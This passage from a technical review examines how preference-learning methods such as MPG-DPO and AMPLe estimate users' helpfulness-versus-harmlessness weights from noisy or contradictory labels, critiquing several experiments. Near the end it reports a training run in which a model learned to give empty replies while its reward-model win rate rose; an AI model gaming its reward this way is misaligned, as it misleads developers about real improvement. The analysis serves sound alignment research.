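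MPG-DPO's stricter filter would keep D for now, because B only ties with D at 0.5. It would also keep A, because B only ties with A at 0.75, so A, B and D all stay. The next question is A against D, the only pair in which each reply beats the other in at least one row. If the user picks D, the range becomes 0.5–0.583, and D stays in the pool only because of its tie with B at 0.5.

This mistake does little harm, because a user who gets B instead of D loses only 0.04. Under the Bradley–Terry model, most mistakes are made in comparing replies of nearly equal value. A misclick or a misread reply can cause a much larger loss.

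### How errors add up

If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the probability that twenty labels are all correct is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. Zhang and colleagues train in batches of 64, and at the same error rate about one batch in 850 would have no wrong labels.

Assuming a constant error rate makes a method that chooses its own questions look more reliable than it is. Each answer narrows the weight set around the truth, so the replies whose order is still unsettled are the ones the user finds hardest to tell apart. For example, MPG-DPO reached a range of 0.375–0.5 after four answers: B over A, B over C, D over A, and D over B. For a user with a weight of 0.45, the error rates on those questions are 23%, 44%, 17% and 40%, so the chance of answering all four correctly is only 21%.

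### Contradiction looks like precision

Suppose the user compares B and D twice and gives a different answer each time. One label requires a helpfulness weight of at least 0.5 and the other requires at most 0.5, so $W$ shrinks to the single point (0.5, 0.5). $W$ would be the same if the user had stated these exact weights and was sure of them.

The value 0.5 is the weight at which B and D tie, so it depends on the replies and is weak evidence about the user. Two opposite labels on A and D would have produced an equally exact 0.583. The same thing happens when the labels come from two people who each answer perfectly. If one has a weight of 0.3 and prefers D, and the other has a weight of 0.6 and prefers B, the algorithm assigns both a weight of 0.5.

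With two objectives, the cone can then never change. It already covers half the plane, so a label that agrees with equal weights adds nothing. A label that disagrees with equal weights would rule out every weighting, and in that case Zhang and colleagues' implementation keeps the previous cone. With five objectives, the weights narrow more slowly. Each contradictory pair of labels leaves only the weights at which the two replies tie, which removes one dimension, so four such pairs in independent directions leave a single weighting.

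### Why the screen lets these labels through

The screen rejects a label only if every row scores the other reply higher, but MPG-DPO asks the user about pairs on which the rows disagree. Whichever reply the user picks, at least one row scores it higher, so the screen can't reject the label, even if the threshold $\tau$ is lowered to zero. This follows from the paper's formulas because the selection rule and the screen use the same rows, as long as the scores are accurate and the pair's selection score is positive.

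The screen can still catch mistakes on pairs with no clear disagreement. MPG-DPO may select such pairs for labelling early in training, when its margins of error are wide.

An early mistake can also make the filter drop the user's favourite reply and the screen reject later correct answers. Suppose the range is 0.375–0.75, where MPG-DPO asks about A and D, and the user picks the burglar's manual, which they do 17% of the time. The range becomes 0.583–0.75. B now beats D strictly at both ends, so the filter drops D, and this user never again sees their favourite reply in that pool. If a later prompt offered the same trade and the user correctly chose the safer reply, both rows would oppose the label, the weaker one by 0.16. That is above the default threshold of 0.1, so the screen would reject the correct answer.

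### When the scores are wrong too

When the scores contain errors, the screen can discard a correct label. MPG-DPO selects pairs using predicted scores but builds the cone from the grades the judge later gives, so a pair that looked disputed under the predicted scores can look one-sided once it is graded. Suppose the range is 0.375–0.583 and the judge gives D a harmlessness of 0.65 instead of 0.90. If the user correctly picks D over B, both rows now count against that choice by at least 0.18, and the screen discards the label.

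An error of that size is one grade on the scale that Zhang and colleagues use, where a judge's whole-number scores from 1 to 5 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Rounding alone can make a correct label rule out the true weight. The user with a weight of 0.45 slightly prefers C, the general account, to E, which suggests trying the windows. With exact scores, this choice implies a weight of at least 0.42. Rounded to the nearest grade, C scores (0.50, 0.50) and E scores (0.25, 0.75), and the same choice implies a weight of at least 0.5.

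Noise in the scores affects close pairs most, because a label's limit depends on the ratio between two score differences. If each reply's harmlessness score can be off by 0.05, the limit from B against D can be anywhere between 0.43 and 0.56. For B against C, where the differences are smaller, the range is 0.09 to 0.52. A developer could reduce this noise by building the cone from the regression's smoother predicted scores, though those predictions have errors too.

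Cautious scoring is a common response to unreliable reward models, but it doesn't suit this task. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat a reply's score $r$ as uncertain and replace it with

$$-b \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/b}\big].$$

A large $b$ gives the average score, and as $b$ approaches zero the formula gives the lowest score considered possible. Suppose ten reward models rate B's harmlessness, eight at 0.6 and two at 0.1. The average is 0.5, the worst case is 0.1, and $b = 0.1$ gives 0.26. A low score is useful for choosing replies because it can stop a system from exploiting a reply that one model overrates. But if the developer also uses the low score to learn weights, the weights will be distorted. With B's harmlessness set to 0.1, choosing D over B only shows that the weight is at most 0.67, and choosing B over D appears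 to show that it is at least 0.67. Learning weights requires scores that are right on average, even if the system uses cautious scores to choose the final reply.

### Keeping a probability for every weight

The most direct repair is to let a label count against some weights without eliminating them. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, do this in a method called AMPLe. It starts with every non-negative weight vector that adds up to 1 equally probable. After each comparison, it multiplies the probability of each weight vector $w$ by

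$$(1-2\gamma)\,\sigma(\beta\, w\cdot x) + \gamma$$

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $x$ is the score difference from the rejected reply to the preferred one and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the factor changes between weights that agree with the label and weights that don't, and $\gamma$, which is below 0.5, sets a floor.

AMPLe uses an infinite $\beta$, which turns the curve into a step. Weights that agree with the label get a factor of $1-\gamma$ and weights that disagree get $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0$ this is a hard limit again, and one wrong label gives the truth a probability of zero forever. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the example develops like this:

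| Helpfulness weight | At the start | After "B over D" (wrong) and "B over A" | After "D over B" | After "D over B" again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 (contains the truth) | 50.0% | 28.6% | 61.5% | 86.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25.0% | 57.1% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25.0% | 14.3% | 7.7% | 2.7% |

The first "D over B" label exactly cancels the mistaken one. Two opposite labels multiply the probability of every weight by the same number, $\gamma(1-\gamma)$, so AMPLe's probabilities return to what they would have been if the user had never compared B and D. The same contradiction leaves MPG-DPO with one exact weight.

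At the end, AMPLe reports the single most probable weight vector and breaks ties at random. After the first "D over B" label, every weight from 0 to 0.75 is equally probable, so AMPLe would report a random one from that range. A developer who wants a set of weights would do better to keep the whole range, which holds 92% of the probability and under which B, C and D all remain candidates.

Oh and colleagues prove that an ordinary Bradley–Terry curve, with a finite $\beta$ and no floor, can settle on the wrong weights. In their counterexample, the true weights are (0.1, 0.9) and the user never errs. Nearly all the questions offer a choice between more and less of the first objective, with the second held equal, and the user always takes more. Each of these answers is a little more probable under a larger first weight, so the estimate drifts towards (1, 0). This is a good reason not to assume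 a noisy user when the user is consistent, but it doesn't count against a Bradley–Terry curve that matches the user's real noise. AMPLe doesn't find the exact weights in this example either. The paper gives AMPLe's expected error as zero, but no question distinguishes between first weights below 0.2, and a random draw from that range misses the true weights by about 0.07 on average.

Choosing $\gamma$ is harder. The convergence theorem requires it to exceed the user's error rate on the worst question in the pool, and near-ties push that rate towards 50%. Among the five replies, the closest pair for a weight of 0.45 is C and E, with an error rate of 46.6%. If $\gamma$ is set just above that, each label shifts the odds by a factor of at most 1.14, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 22 more labels on one side than on the other. With $\gamma = 0.2$, a difference of three labels is enough,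 but the theorem no longer applies. Oh and colleagues compared values from 0.1 to 0.3, though only with a simulated user who made no mistakes.

AMPLe picks the question whose two answers are closest to equally probable by its estimate. From a uniform start, the first question is B against D, which this user gets wrong 40% of the time. AMPLe also takes more computation than updating a cone, because with several objectives it must estimate these probabilities from random samples, and it discards the first 50,000 steps of each sampling run.

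The same approach works for limits that people state outright. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to radiotherapy planning, where a clinician might aim for more than 95% tumour coverage and refuse anything below 90%. The method treats each stated number as a noisy measurement of the clinician's true limit and updates a bell-shaped distribution over that limit. A developer could treat a stated range such as "between 0.3 and 0.6" the same way. But the method fixes the amount of noise in advance, so the distribution narrows as much when two statements conflict as when they agree. The estimate appears just as certain after someone says 0.5 and then 0.7 as after someone says 0.6 twice, which is a milder form of the collapse in MPG-DPO.

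### Slack in the limits

A developer who prefers to keep a weight set can loosen the limits instead. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) allows each answer a margin of error, as Zilberstein and colleagues do, but caps the total. For weights and score differences, this becomes

$$w\cdot x_s \ge -\varepsilon_s, \qquad \varepsilon_s \ge 0, \qquad \sum_s \varepsilon_s \le \Gamma.$$

This suits mistakes about close calls, since a small budget $\Gamma$ can't accommodate an answer that is far off. In the example, a budget of 0.04 is just enough to readmit the true weight. But the method has no way to identify the wrong label, so it also loosens the correct one, and the range becomes 0.45–0.85. D is again safe from elimination, and so is the burglar's manual, which has the highest value at a weight of 0.85.

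Slack also only reduces the collapse. After two opposite labels on B and D, a budget of 0.04 leaves the range 0.45–0.55, which is still centred on the tie, and its width depends on the budget the developer chose. If the user keeps contradicting themselves, the range shrinks towards 0.5 unless the budget grows with the number of answers.

The alternative is to limit how many labels can be wrong. *Efficiently Computing the Quasiconcave Envelope with Incomplete Information* (2020) describes both versions, and implements this one with a yes-or-no variable that marks a comparison as mistaken. If the developer allows one mistake among "B over D", "D over B" and "B over A", the range is 0–0.75, the same as if the user had never compared B and D. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) outlines a similar variable for each answer, so that a later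 step can undo an early error.

*Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that allowing for a limited number of wrong answers turns a linear programme into a mixed-integer one, which can take far longer to solve. With twenty labels and a 10% error rate, the developer has to allow for up to four mistakes to be 96% sure of covering them all, which leaves 6,196 possible sets of wrong labels.

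Slack can't correct a wrong model of the user, and may hide the error. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) constructs a case in which a person follows prospect theory, which distorts probabilities and treats gains and losses differently. An analyst who assumes ordinary expected utility then rules out the person's true utility function, even though the person answered correctly.

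Something similar can happen with the five replies. Suppose a user refuses any reply with a harmlessness below 0.55 and otherwise wants the most helpful one. They prefer C to B, which requires a helpfulness weight of at most 0.375, and C to D, which requires at least 0.583. No acceptable weight fits both preferences. If these were its only two labels, MPG-DPO would fit them with negative weights, which would mean that the user wanted less helpfulness and less harmlessness. With non-negative weights and the smallest budget that makes the labels compatible, 0.067, the learned helpfulness weight is 0.583. The best reply at that weight is B, which the user would refuse.

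### Asking again

Repeating questions can reduce the effect of random mistakes. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses a simple method in which the algorithm asks each question $R$ times and takes the majority answer, which multiplies the number of questions by $R$. For A against D, where the user errs 17% of the time, asking five times raises the chance of a correct majority to 96%. For B against D, asking three times raises it only from 60% to 65%, and reaching 95% requires asking about 67 times. B and D differ by only 0.04, so a developer would usually do better to leave the pair unresolved than to ask that many questions.

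The calculation assumes that errors are independent across repeats. But a person who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it, and a language model acting as a simulated rater may return the same label each time. Zhang and colleagues put the two replies in a random order for each query, so repeats could average out a habit of favouring whichever reply comes first. Repeats can't remove a bias towards a feature of the reply itself. If the user overvalued B by 0.06 because it is longer, they would pick it 55% of the time, and the majority of 67 repeats would be wrong in about four cases out of five.

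### Worst-case sets around the labels

Recent work on robust alignment protects the training of the language model, rather than the weights, from wrong and conflicting labels. These methods treat the recorded preferences as approximate and train the model for the worst case within some distance of them. They could replace the DPO step in MPG-DPO, but the cone would still need a separate correction.

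Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, let the probability of each preference differ from the recorded one by up to $\rho$ in either direction. They prove that the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty,

$$L_{\text{robust}} = L + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,|h|,$$

where $\lambda$ is proportional to $\rho$ and $h$ is the change that training has made to the log-odds between two replies. The reason is simple. Reversing a label changes the loss on that pair in proportion to $h$, so the worst case always pushes each probability to the end of its range that hurts more. The model therefore pays for every strong opinion, whether or not the labels behind it are right.

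In the paper's experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose among 12 replies per prompt, using preferences biased towards a style unrelated to quality. With $\rho = 0.075$, the robust version cut the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932. Its loss on the true preferences was 0.6931, slightly worse than the ordinary version's 0.6923. But 0.6931 is $\ln 2$, the loss of a model at the start of training, and the average $|h|$ had fallen from 0.49 to 0.0025. The robust model was protected from bad labels because it had learned almost nothing from any labels. Li and colleagues also used the true bias to set $\rho$, and they acknowledge that its size is unknown in practice.

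Other versions differ mainly in the shape of the set. Wu and Qian (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, handle rankings of several replies, which near-ties and inconsistent raters can put in the wrong order. They show that the worst ranking is the reverse of the model's current one, so the algorithm can sort the replies instead of checking every possible order (120 for five replies). Under certain conditions, *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) guarantees a minimum win rate for every set of preferences close enough to the recorded ones. None of these guarantees covers errors outside the chosen set. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, warns that labels can be systematically wrong and that guarding against the worst case can lower average performance.

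A tolerance on probabilities might be more useful for learning the weights. Hahami and colleagues point out that a plain label is the same for a 51% preference and a 99% preference. Suppose the developer instead records that the user picked D over B in 60% of many repeats, and allows the true rate to be 10 percentage points higher or lower. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a scale of 10, the helpfulness weight then lies between 0.39 and 0.5, a range that includes the true value, 0.45. But the developer has to know the scale. If the user's choices followed a scale of 5, the same record would allow any weight from 0.29 to 0.5.

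## Experiments with simulated raters

So far, experiments on AMPLe, MPG-DPO and PrefUCB have used simulated raters instead of human ones. One kind of simulated rater is a formula with known weights, which lets an experimenter check whether a method recovers them. Another kind is a language model, which probably gives more realistic labels but has no known weights to recover.

### Recovering known weights

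AMPLe, which keeps a probability for every weight vector, has the cleanest test because the user's true weights are known. Oh and colleagues simulated a user who gives a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness, 0.2 to harmlessness and 0.1 to humour. Reward models score the replies on these qualities, and the user chooses between two replies according to the Bradley–Terry model. When the choice depends less sharply on the difference in value, the user picks the worse reply more often. The main test uses 1,000 pairs drawn from 320 replies to a single prompt. A second task uses summaries scored on three other qualities.

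The table gives the share of pairs for which the learned weights predict the wrong preference.

| Task | Wrong labels | Comparisons | AMPLe | Same update, random questions | Chosen questions, ordinary Bradley–Terry update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | None | 10 | 2.7% | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Assistant | None | 20 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Assistant | About 10% | 10 | 4.0% | 11.0% | 5.8% |
| Assistant | About 10% | 20 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
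| Assistant | About 10% | 100 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Summary | 23% | 10 | 8.7% | 21.8% | 24.3% |
| Summary | 23% | 20 | 5.8% | 11.6% | 25.7% |
| Summary | 23% | 100 | 2.8% | 8.3% | 6.4% |

Choosing the comparisons instead of drawing them at random saved a lot of labelling. On the noisy summary task, AMPLe did about as well after 10 chosen comparisons as after 100 random ones. On the noisy assistant task, it would have needed between 20 and 100 random comparisons to match its result after 10 chosen ones. In a third task with four qualities, the estimate settled within 20 comparisons when the user made no mistakes and within 40 when 9.5% of the labels were wrong.

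The conditions were favourable, though. The simulated user values replies by the same weighted sum that AMPLe assumes, computed from the same scores that AMPLe is given. The wrong labels are random errors, mostly between replies of nearly equal value. No simulated user consistently prefers long answers or rejects every reply below some level of harmlessness. When each question came from a different prompt, as it would with a real user, the estimates were worse, although AMPLe still did best.

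Oh and colleagues also picked true weights close to the points where many pairs of replies tie, to make the differences between methods clear. This probably matters less, because AMPLe also outperformed the other methods when they repeated the assistant test with true weights from across the possible range.

### Training on a language model's choices

Zhang and colleagues tested MPG-DPO on three models with seven billion parameters each. The method learns a cone from a user's choices and uses it to pick the next pair to label. The simulated rater was Kimi-K3, a large open language model. Prometheus 2, a smaller model built for grading, scored correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality. Every method was allowed the same number of labels during training.

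The results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, are below. Online DPO labels a pair of replies that the model generated. APL (active preference learning) chooses pairs using the model's uncertainty and estimated rewards, and APL+MD also accounts for uncertainty in the five scores. The last four rows show MPG-DPO and versions of it with a part removed or replaced. All figures are win rates in per cent. The TL;DR test compares the model's summaries with human-written ones, and the other two tests use general requests.

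| Method | TL;DR | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 63.38 | 59.03 | 54.68 |
| APL | 64.02 | 59.13 | 54.94 |
| APL+MD | 64.34 | 59.41 | 55.08 |
| MPG-DPO without filtering | 64.04 | 58.88 | 54.74 |
| MPG-DPO with filtering, then a random pair | 64.12 | 59.02 | 54.82 |
| MPG-DPO with a fixed Pareto cone | 64.43 | 59.23 | 55.02 |
| Full MPG-DPO | 65.31 | 60.71 | 56.04 |

The full method beat online DPO by 1.68 points on AlpacaEval 2, or about one extra win in every 60 prompts. The gain was between 1.0 and 1.9 points across all three models and all three win rates. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the result. The standard deviation doesn't account for variation due to the choice of test prompts.

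Filtering alone did not improve the AlpacaEval 2 score. With filtering and a random choice from the remaining replies, the win rate was 59.02%, against 59.03% for online DPO. The gain on Arena-Hard was only 0.14 points, and the gain on summaries was 0.74. Without filtering, choosing the pair with the strongest disagreement also barely changed the AlpacaEval 2 score. So almost all of the gain on general requests came from using the two steps together.

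This is plausibly because the pair with the strongest disagreement in an unfiltered pool may include a reply that is worse than a third reply under every acceptable weight. The filter removes such replies, but many of the remaining pairs may still contain nearly equal replies, so the model may learn little from a random pair.

The gain also depended on the learned cone. Using both steps with the Pareto cone gave only 59.23%, which is unsurprising because Pareto dominance removes few replies. But the learned cone both reflects the rater's choices and usually removes more replies than the Pareto cone. A useful control would be a cone learned from the same comparisons with the labels shuffled. If that did nearly as well, the rater's trade-offs would not be the reason for the gain.

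Zhang and colleagues also compared MPG-DPO with other ways of using the five scores. The most informative comparison was with a method that fits a single set of weights to past choices with a Bradley–Terry model, then selects the pair whose label is expected to reveal most about those weights. This method had the same scores, the same number of labels and the same comparisons collected before training, and it reached 59.21% on AlpacaEval 2, 1.5 points below MPG-DPO. MPG-DPO therefore didn't win just by having more information. The result doesn't show that the cone was a better estimate of the rater's weights, because a pair that reveals a lot about the weights may be a poor training example.

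### Whether the cone was right

None of these results measures how accurate the cone is. Kimi-K3 has no known trade-off weights to compare it with, and a win rate can rise for reasons unrelated to those weights.

Zhang and colleagues measured the share of replies the filter removed at four stages of training and found that it rose. They interpret this as the cone encoding more about the rater's preferences. But the share would also rise if wrong labels had narrowed the weight set around the wrong weights, as in the example where a single mistake removed the user's favourite reply. It could also rise if the cone never changed, because the score predictions become more certain as data accumulate.

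A better test would hold back some of the rater's comparisons and count how often the filter would have discarded the reply the rater preferred. When the rater is a formula, the experimenters could also check directly whether the true weights were still in the set.

Tests of MPG-DPO's settings weakly suggest that the cone may not need to match the rater's choices closely. A higher limit on the number of rows in $W$ brings the cone closer to those choices, so it should improve performance if a close match matters. Performance did improve as the limit rose from a small number of rows, but then fell slightly.

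### Who wrote the questions and the grades

Zhang and colleagues also prompted the simulated rater, Kimi-K3, to write the rubrics that Prometheus 2 used for grading. The five scores may therefore reflect Kimi-K3's criteria better than they would reflect a person's. Zhang and colleagues report that using more of the five objectives improved the results, but they acknowledge that this trend may partly reflect how relevant the rubrics were to the rater.

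MPG-DPO's win rate with Qwen2.5-7B rose to 61.73% on AlpacaEval 2 and 58.13% on Arena-Hard when Kimi-K2.6 replaced the original grader. Its lead over online DPO grew from 1.68 to 2.70 points on AlpacaEval 2 and from 1.36 to 3.45 points on Arena-Hard. This fits the earlier calculations about score errors, because better grades should give a more accurate cone. However, the new grader belongs to the same model family as the rater, so the larger lead may only reflect similarities in how the two models score replies.

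A separate experiment was meant to test personalisation. Three language models served in turn as the rater, and each also judged the finished model. MPG-DPO had the highest average win rate in every case, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the rater, its lead over the best rival was only 0.10 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.21 on Arena-Hard, both smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.4.

Even a clear win there would be weak evidence of personalisation. If all three raters score well-organised answers highly, a method that produces more of them will win with all three. To separate personal taste from general quality, each rater would have to compare the model trained on its own labels with the models trained on the other raters' labels. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

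### Does choosing pairs help at all?

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026, a different team from AMPLe's) gives a reason to be sceptical of small gains from choosing pairs. It compares random pairs with APL in online DPO. Its version of APL picks the prompts on which the model is least certain, and then the pairs of replies with the largest difference in the rewards implied by the model's own probabilities.

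On harmlessness data, they trained three small models with each of four automatic judges supplying the labels. APL had the higher average win rate in six of the twelve combinations, and random selection had the higher one in the other six. With GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the four judges, random selection won every time:

| Model | Random pairs | APL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
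| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

APL was also slower, taking 181 seconds for one cycle of choosing pairs and training on them, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. If a language model supplies the labels, a developer could use that extra time to label many more random pairs. APL's slowness matters less with human raters, whose time may cost far more than the computing.

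The results don't directly contradict those for MPG-DPO. *Random Is Hard to Beat* covers only one selection rule and no model above seven billion parameters, and MPG-DPO selects for disagreement between weightings instead of a large gap in reward. The two studies' results for APL agree. Zhang and colleagues included APL among the methods they compared with MPG-DPO, and on AlpacaEval 2 it scored within 0.12 points of online DPO for all three models. They therefore report a gain from MPG-DPO where a well-known method produced almost none, and it would be good to see another team reproduce it.

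AMPLe's large reduction in the number of questions is easier to believe because it has to find only two or three unknown numbers. A well-chosen question can rule out, or at least count against, half of the remaining possibilities. Online DPO has to adjust a whole language model, and each comparison contributes only a little, so a random pair of the model's own replies may be nearly as useful as a carefully chosen one. A developer could reasonably select questions carefully when learning a user's weights and use random pairs for training.

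APL's one advantage was in preserving the model's general ability, which collapsed in some runs with random selection. Gemma-2B lost an average of 12 points on standard benchmarks when it trained on random pairs labelled by DeBERTa, a weak judge, but only 0.4 points with APL. The losses varied enormously between runs, so a few very large ones account for most of the average.

One of the collapses shows how badly a simulated rater can mislead. Gemma-2B was trained on labels from Beaver-7B, a reward model from a safety project. Its replies to 16 test prompts averaged 206 characters before training, and by step 500 all 16 were empty. Empty replies are harmless, but no person would say the model had improved. Its win rate, as judged by the same reward model, had nevertheless risen above 70%.

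### Choosing among models and trading strategies

Ma and colleagues tested PrefUCB without any rater. They wrote the preference matrices themselves and gave them to the algorithm, so the experiments show how well it uses a given $W$, but not whether that $W$ could be learned from choices.

The first test used 42 language models from a public leaderboard and seven measured capabilities, including reasoning, multitasking and processing speed. In each of 10,000 rounds, an algorithm picked a model and received random scores whose average was that model's true score. The models didn't answer any prompts during the test. Ma and colleagues wrote a two-row matrix for each of four imagined uses, such as legal document review, and repeated each run ten times.

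PrefUCB picked an undominated model in 69% to 95% of rounds, depending on the use, compared with 65% to 70% for the best competing method. When $W$ contained no trade-offs, so that the cone was the Pareto cone, PrefUCB did about as well as a standard Pareto method, as expected.

These percentages depend on matrices that mistakenly treat acceptable trades as weights, as described earlier. In the matrix for high-frequency trading, one row gives advanced problem-solving a weight of −1. PrefUCB's choices averaged 0.804 for speed, against 0.650 for the best rival, which is a real improvement for a user who needs speed. They averaged 0.374 for problem-solving, against 0.466 for the same rival. Ma and colleagues count the lower score as a second success, though the trader gains nothing from it.

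The choice of baselines also makes the results hard to interpret. Two of the three don't use the trade-offs in $W$, and the third uses a randomly chosen row of $W$ as its fixed weights. The experiments leave out the natural baseline, an ordinary bandit algorithm with one fixed middle weighting, so they can't show whether PrefUCB's worst-case rule has any practical advantage over it.

In the second test, the algorithm chose one of ten strategies each day for trading 36 New York Stock Exchange shares. It then received seven measures of performance, such as growth in wealth and drawdown, the fall from a previous peak. The data covered 5,651 trading days. Ma and colleagues used the strategies' past performance to build three-row matrices for eight investment mandates, giving more weight to measures that varied more.

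PrefUCB had the lowest loss in seven of the eight mandates. The loss counts each dominated choice in proportion to its gap. For aggressive growth, PrefUCB's loss was 0.142, half that of the best rival, and for low volatility it was 0.790 against 0.806. In the eighth mandate, high-frequency trading, the Pareto method was ahead by a negligible 0.002.

Negative weights are a problem here too. Ma and colleagues reverse the drawdown scale so that a higher score means a smaller fall. The low-volatility mandate gives drawdown a weight of about 0.7, but the aggressive-growth mandate gives it −0.3, so a deeper fall counts as an improvement under that mandate.

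The training and test data may also overlap. Ma and colleagues derived the mandates from a training portion of the price history, but they describe the test as covering the whole history. If it did, the matrices already contained some information about the test period.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Neither MPG-DPO nor PrefUCB has a reported language-model experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness. MPG-DPO's five objectives all concern the quality of an answer, and PrefUCB's seven are capabilities. None of them would distinguish the burglar's manual from the locksmith's phone number by how harmful each is. Conflicts between clarity and conciseness are probably milder than those between helpfulness and harmlessness, and mistakes about them certainly matter less.

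*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer test. Its method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), takes fixed weights and changes how training handles conflicts between objectives. It doesn't learn weights or use a weight set.

For each piece of text that the model generates, training estimates an advantage on every objective, meaning how much better or worse the result is than expected. The usual approach adds up the weighted advantages and reinforces the text if the total is positive. PLC shrinks a negative advantage when the other objectives gain. With two objectives and the scaling parameter set to 1, it multiplies the loss on one objective by

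$$m = \frac{2}{1 + e^{S}},$$

where $S$ is the advantage on the other. The larger the gain, the more of the loss PLC forgives. Tan and colleagues argue that this helps training escape from poor compromises, where every route to a better model first makes one objective worse. They also argue that the leniency fades as training settles.

While it lasts, however, the leniency changes what the weights mean, so a developer who sets equal weights to get a one-for-one exchange will not get one. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weights, and a piece of text gains 1 in helpfulness and loses 1.5 in harmlessness. The ordinary total is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25, so training discourages the text. PLC multiplies the loss by 0.54, which makes the total about +0.10, so training encourages it. A gain of 1 can now offset a loss of up to 1.86. The same applies in the other direction, so a large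 gain in harmlessness can offset an even larger loss of helpfulness.

Tan and colleagues trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on HH-RLHF, weighting the objectives equally. They scored the outputs with reward models and, separately, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge. The table shows results for the larger model. GAPO is another method, which adjusts conflicting training updates, and RiC is described below.

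| Training | Judge: helpful | Judge: harmless | Reward model: helpful | Reward model: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 5.79 | 8.47 | 1.91 | −1.23 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.57 | 8.71 | −0.35 | 1.12 |
| RiC | 4.41 | 8.56 | 1.42 | −0.10 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 1.72 | −0.33 |
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 1.93 | 0.18 |

The labels of the first two rows are swapped here because the original labels are almost certainly wrong. In the original, the model listed as trained for helpfulness is much less helpful than the other on both measures. Some of the published averages also don't match the scores beside them. For example, PLC's two reward-model scores average 1.06, but the paper gives 0.89.

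PLC beat GAPO and RiC on both objectives, whether Tan and colleagues scored them with the reward models or the judge. But a developer would see a difficult trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness in the reward models' scores and hardly any in the judge's. With the reward models, training only for helpfulness gave a harmlessness score 2.35 points lower than training only for harmlessness, and PLC scored in between. With the judge, the difference was just 0.24 points, and PLC scored higher on harmlessness than the model trained only for harmlessness.

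The published spreads, 1.3 to 2.8 points for the larger model, measure variation between test prompts, not how much the averages would change if Tan and colleagues retrained the models. The judge also gave PLC's smaller model a slightly higher overall score than its larger one, 7.56 against 7.49, so these scores may be a poor measure of the general quality of the answers.

### Models that accept any weight

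PLC needs a new training run for each set of weights. RiC (Rewards-in-Context) avoids this by putting information about the desired rewards in the prompt, so one trained model can serve users with different priorities. But with the equal weights used in the PLC experiment, the judge rated RiC 1.3 points less helpful and 0.7 points less harmless than PLC.

A developer can give such a model weights learned from comparisons. Oh and colleagues combined AMPLe with RiC and generated replies after ten comparisons. Replies based on AMPLe's estimate won 76% of the time against replies based on the same update with random questions. But an accurate estimate helps only to the extent that the model follows the requested weights, and the underlying model did so erratically enough that Oh and colleagues had to generate extra replies and reject some of them.

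A model that follows the weights may produce answers a developer would never want to release. In one set of sample replies, the user asks for the best way to break somebody's hand. After five comparisons, the error in the learned weights was 0.38, and the model refused and suggested seeking help. After ten, the error had fallen to 0.09, and the model began listing methods. The user in Oh and colleagues' main assistant test puts 70% of the weight on helpfulness, so the second answer was probably better by that user's standards.

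## Evidence from human judgements on the linear model

Oh and colleagues programmed the simulated users in the AMPLe experiments to choose by a weighted sum. Real people may not choose this way, in which case a developer could collect careful labels, apply every formula correctly and still learn weights that don't describe anyone's preferences. The human data on this question are patchy, and several of the strongest objections to the linear model are theorems rather than observations.

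### How much raters agree

It helps to know whether people agree about helpfulness and harm before asking whether they share weights. Researchers measure agreement with coefficients such as kappa and alpha, which are 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

People seem to agree moderately about which replies are more helpful. For *SHARD* (2026), a paper on a safety training method, three crowdworkers compared two replies to each of 50 prompts and chose the more helpful one or called a tie. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.48. All three gave different answers on only one prompt, compared with about eleven expected if they had answered at random.

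Estimates of agreement on harm vary more, partly because the rated material varies more. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated how harmful models' responses were, and alpha was 0.80. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), kappa was only 0.55 for whether a prompt was harmful, but the prompts were borderline cases that a safety classifier had got wrong. A low coefficient can also mean that the responses barely differed. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports low alphas for Claude models and GPT-5, although nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring points on the scale.

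Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than other raters do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated replies about mental health. Only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected differences between the replies, and the rest was disagreement and measurement error. The experts disagreed most on the highest-stakes items. They disagreed because they used different clinical frameworks, so rating more carefully would probably not remove the disagreement.

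### Slips and lasting differences

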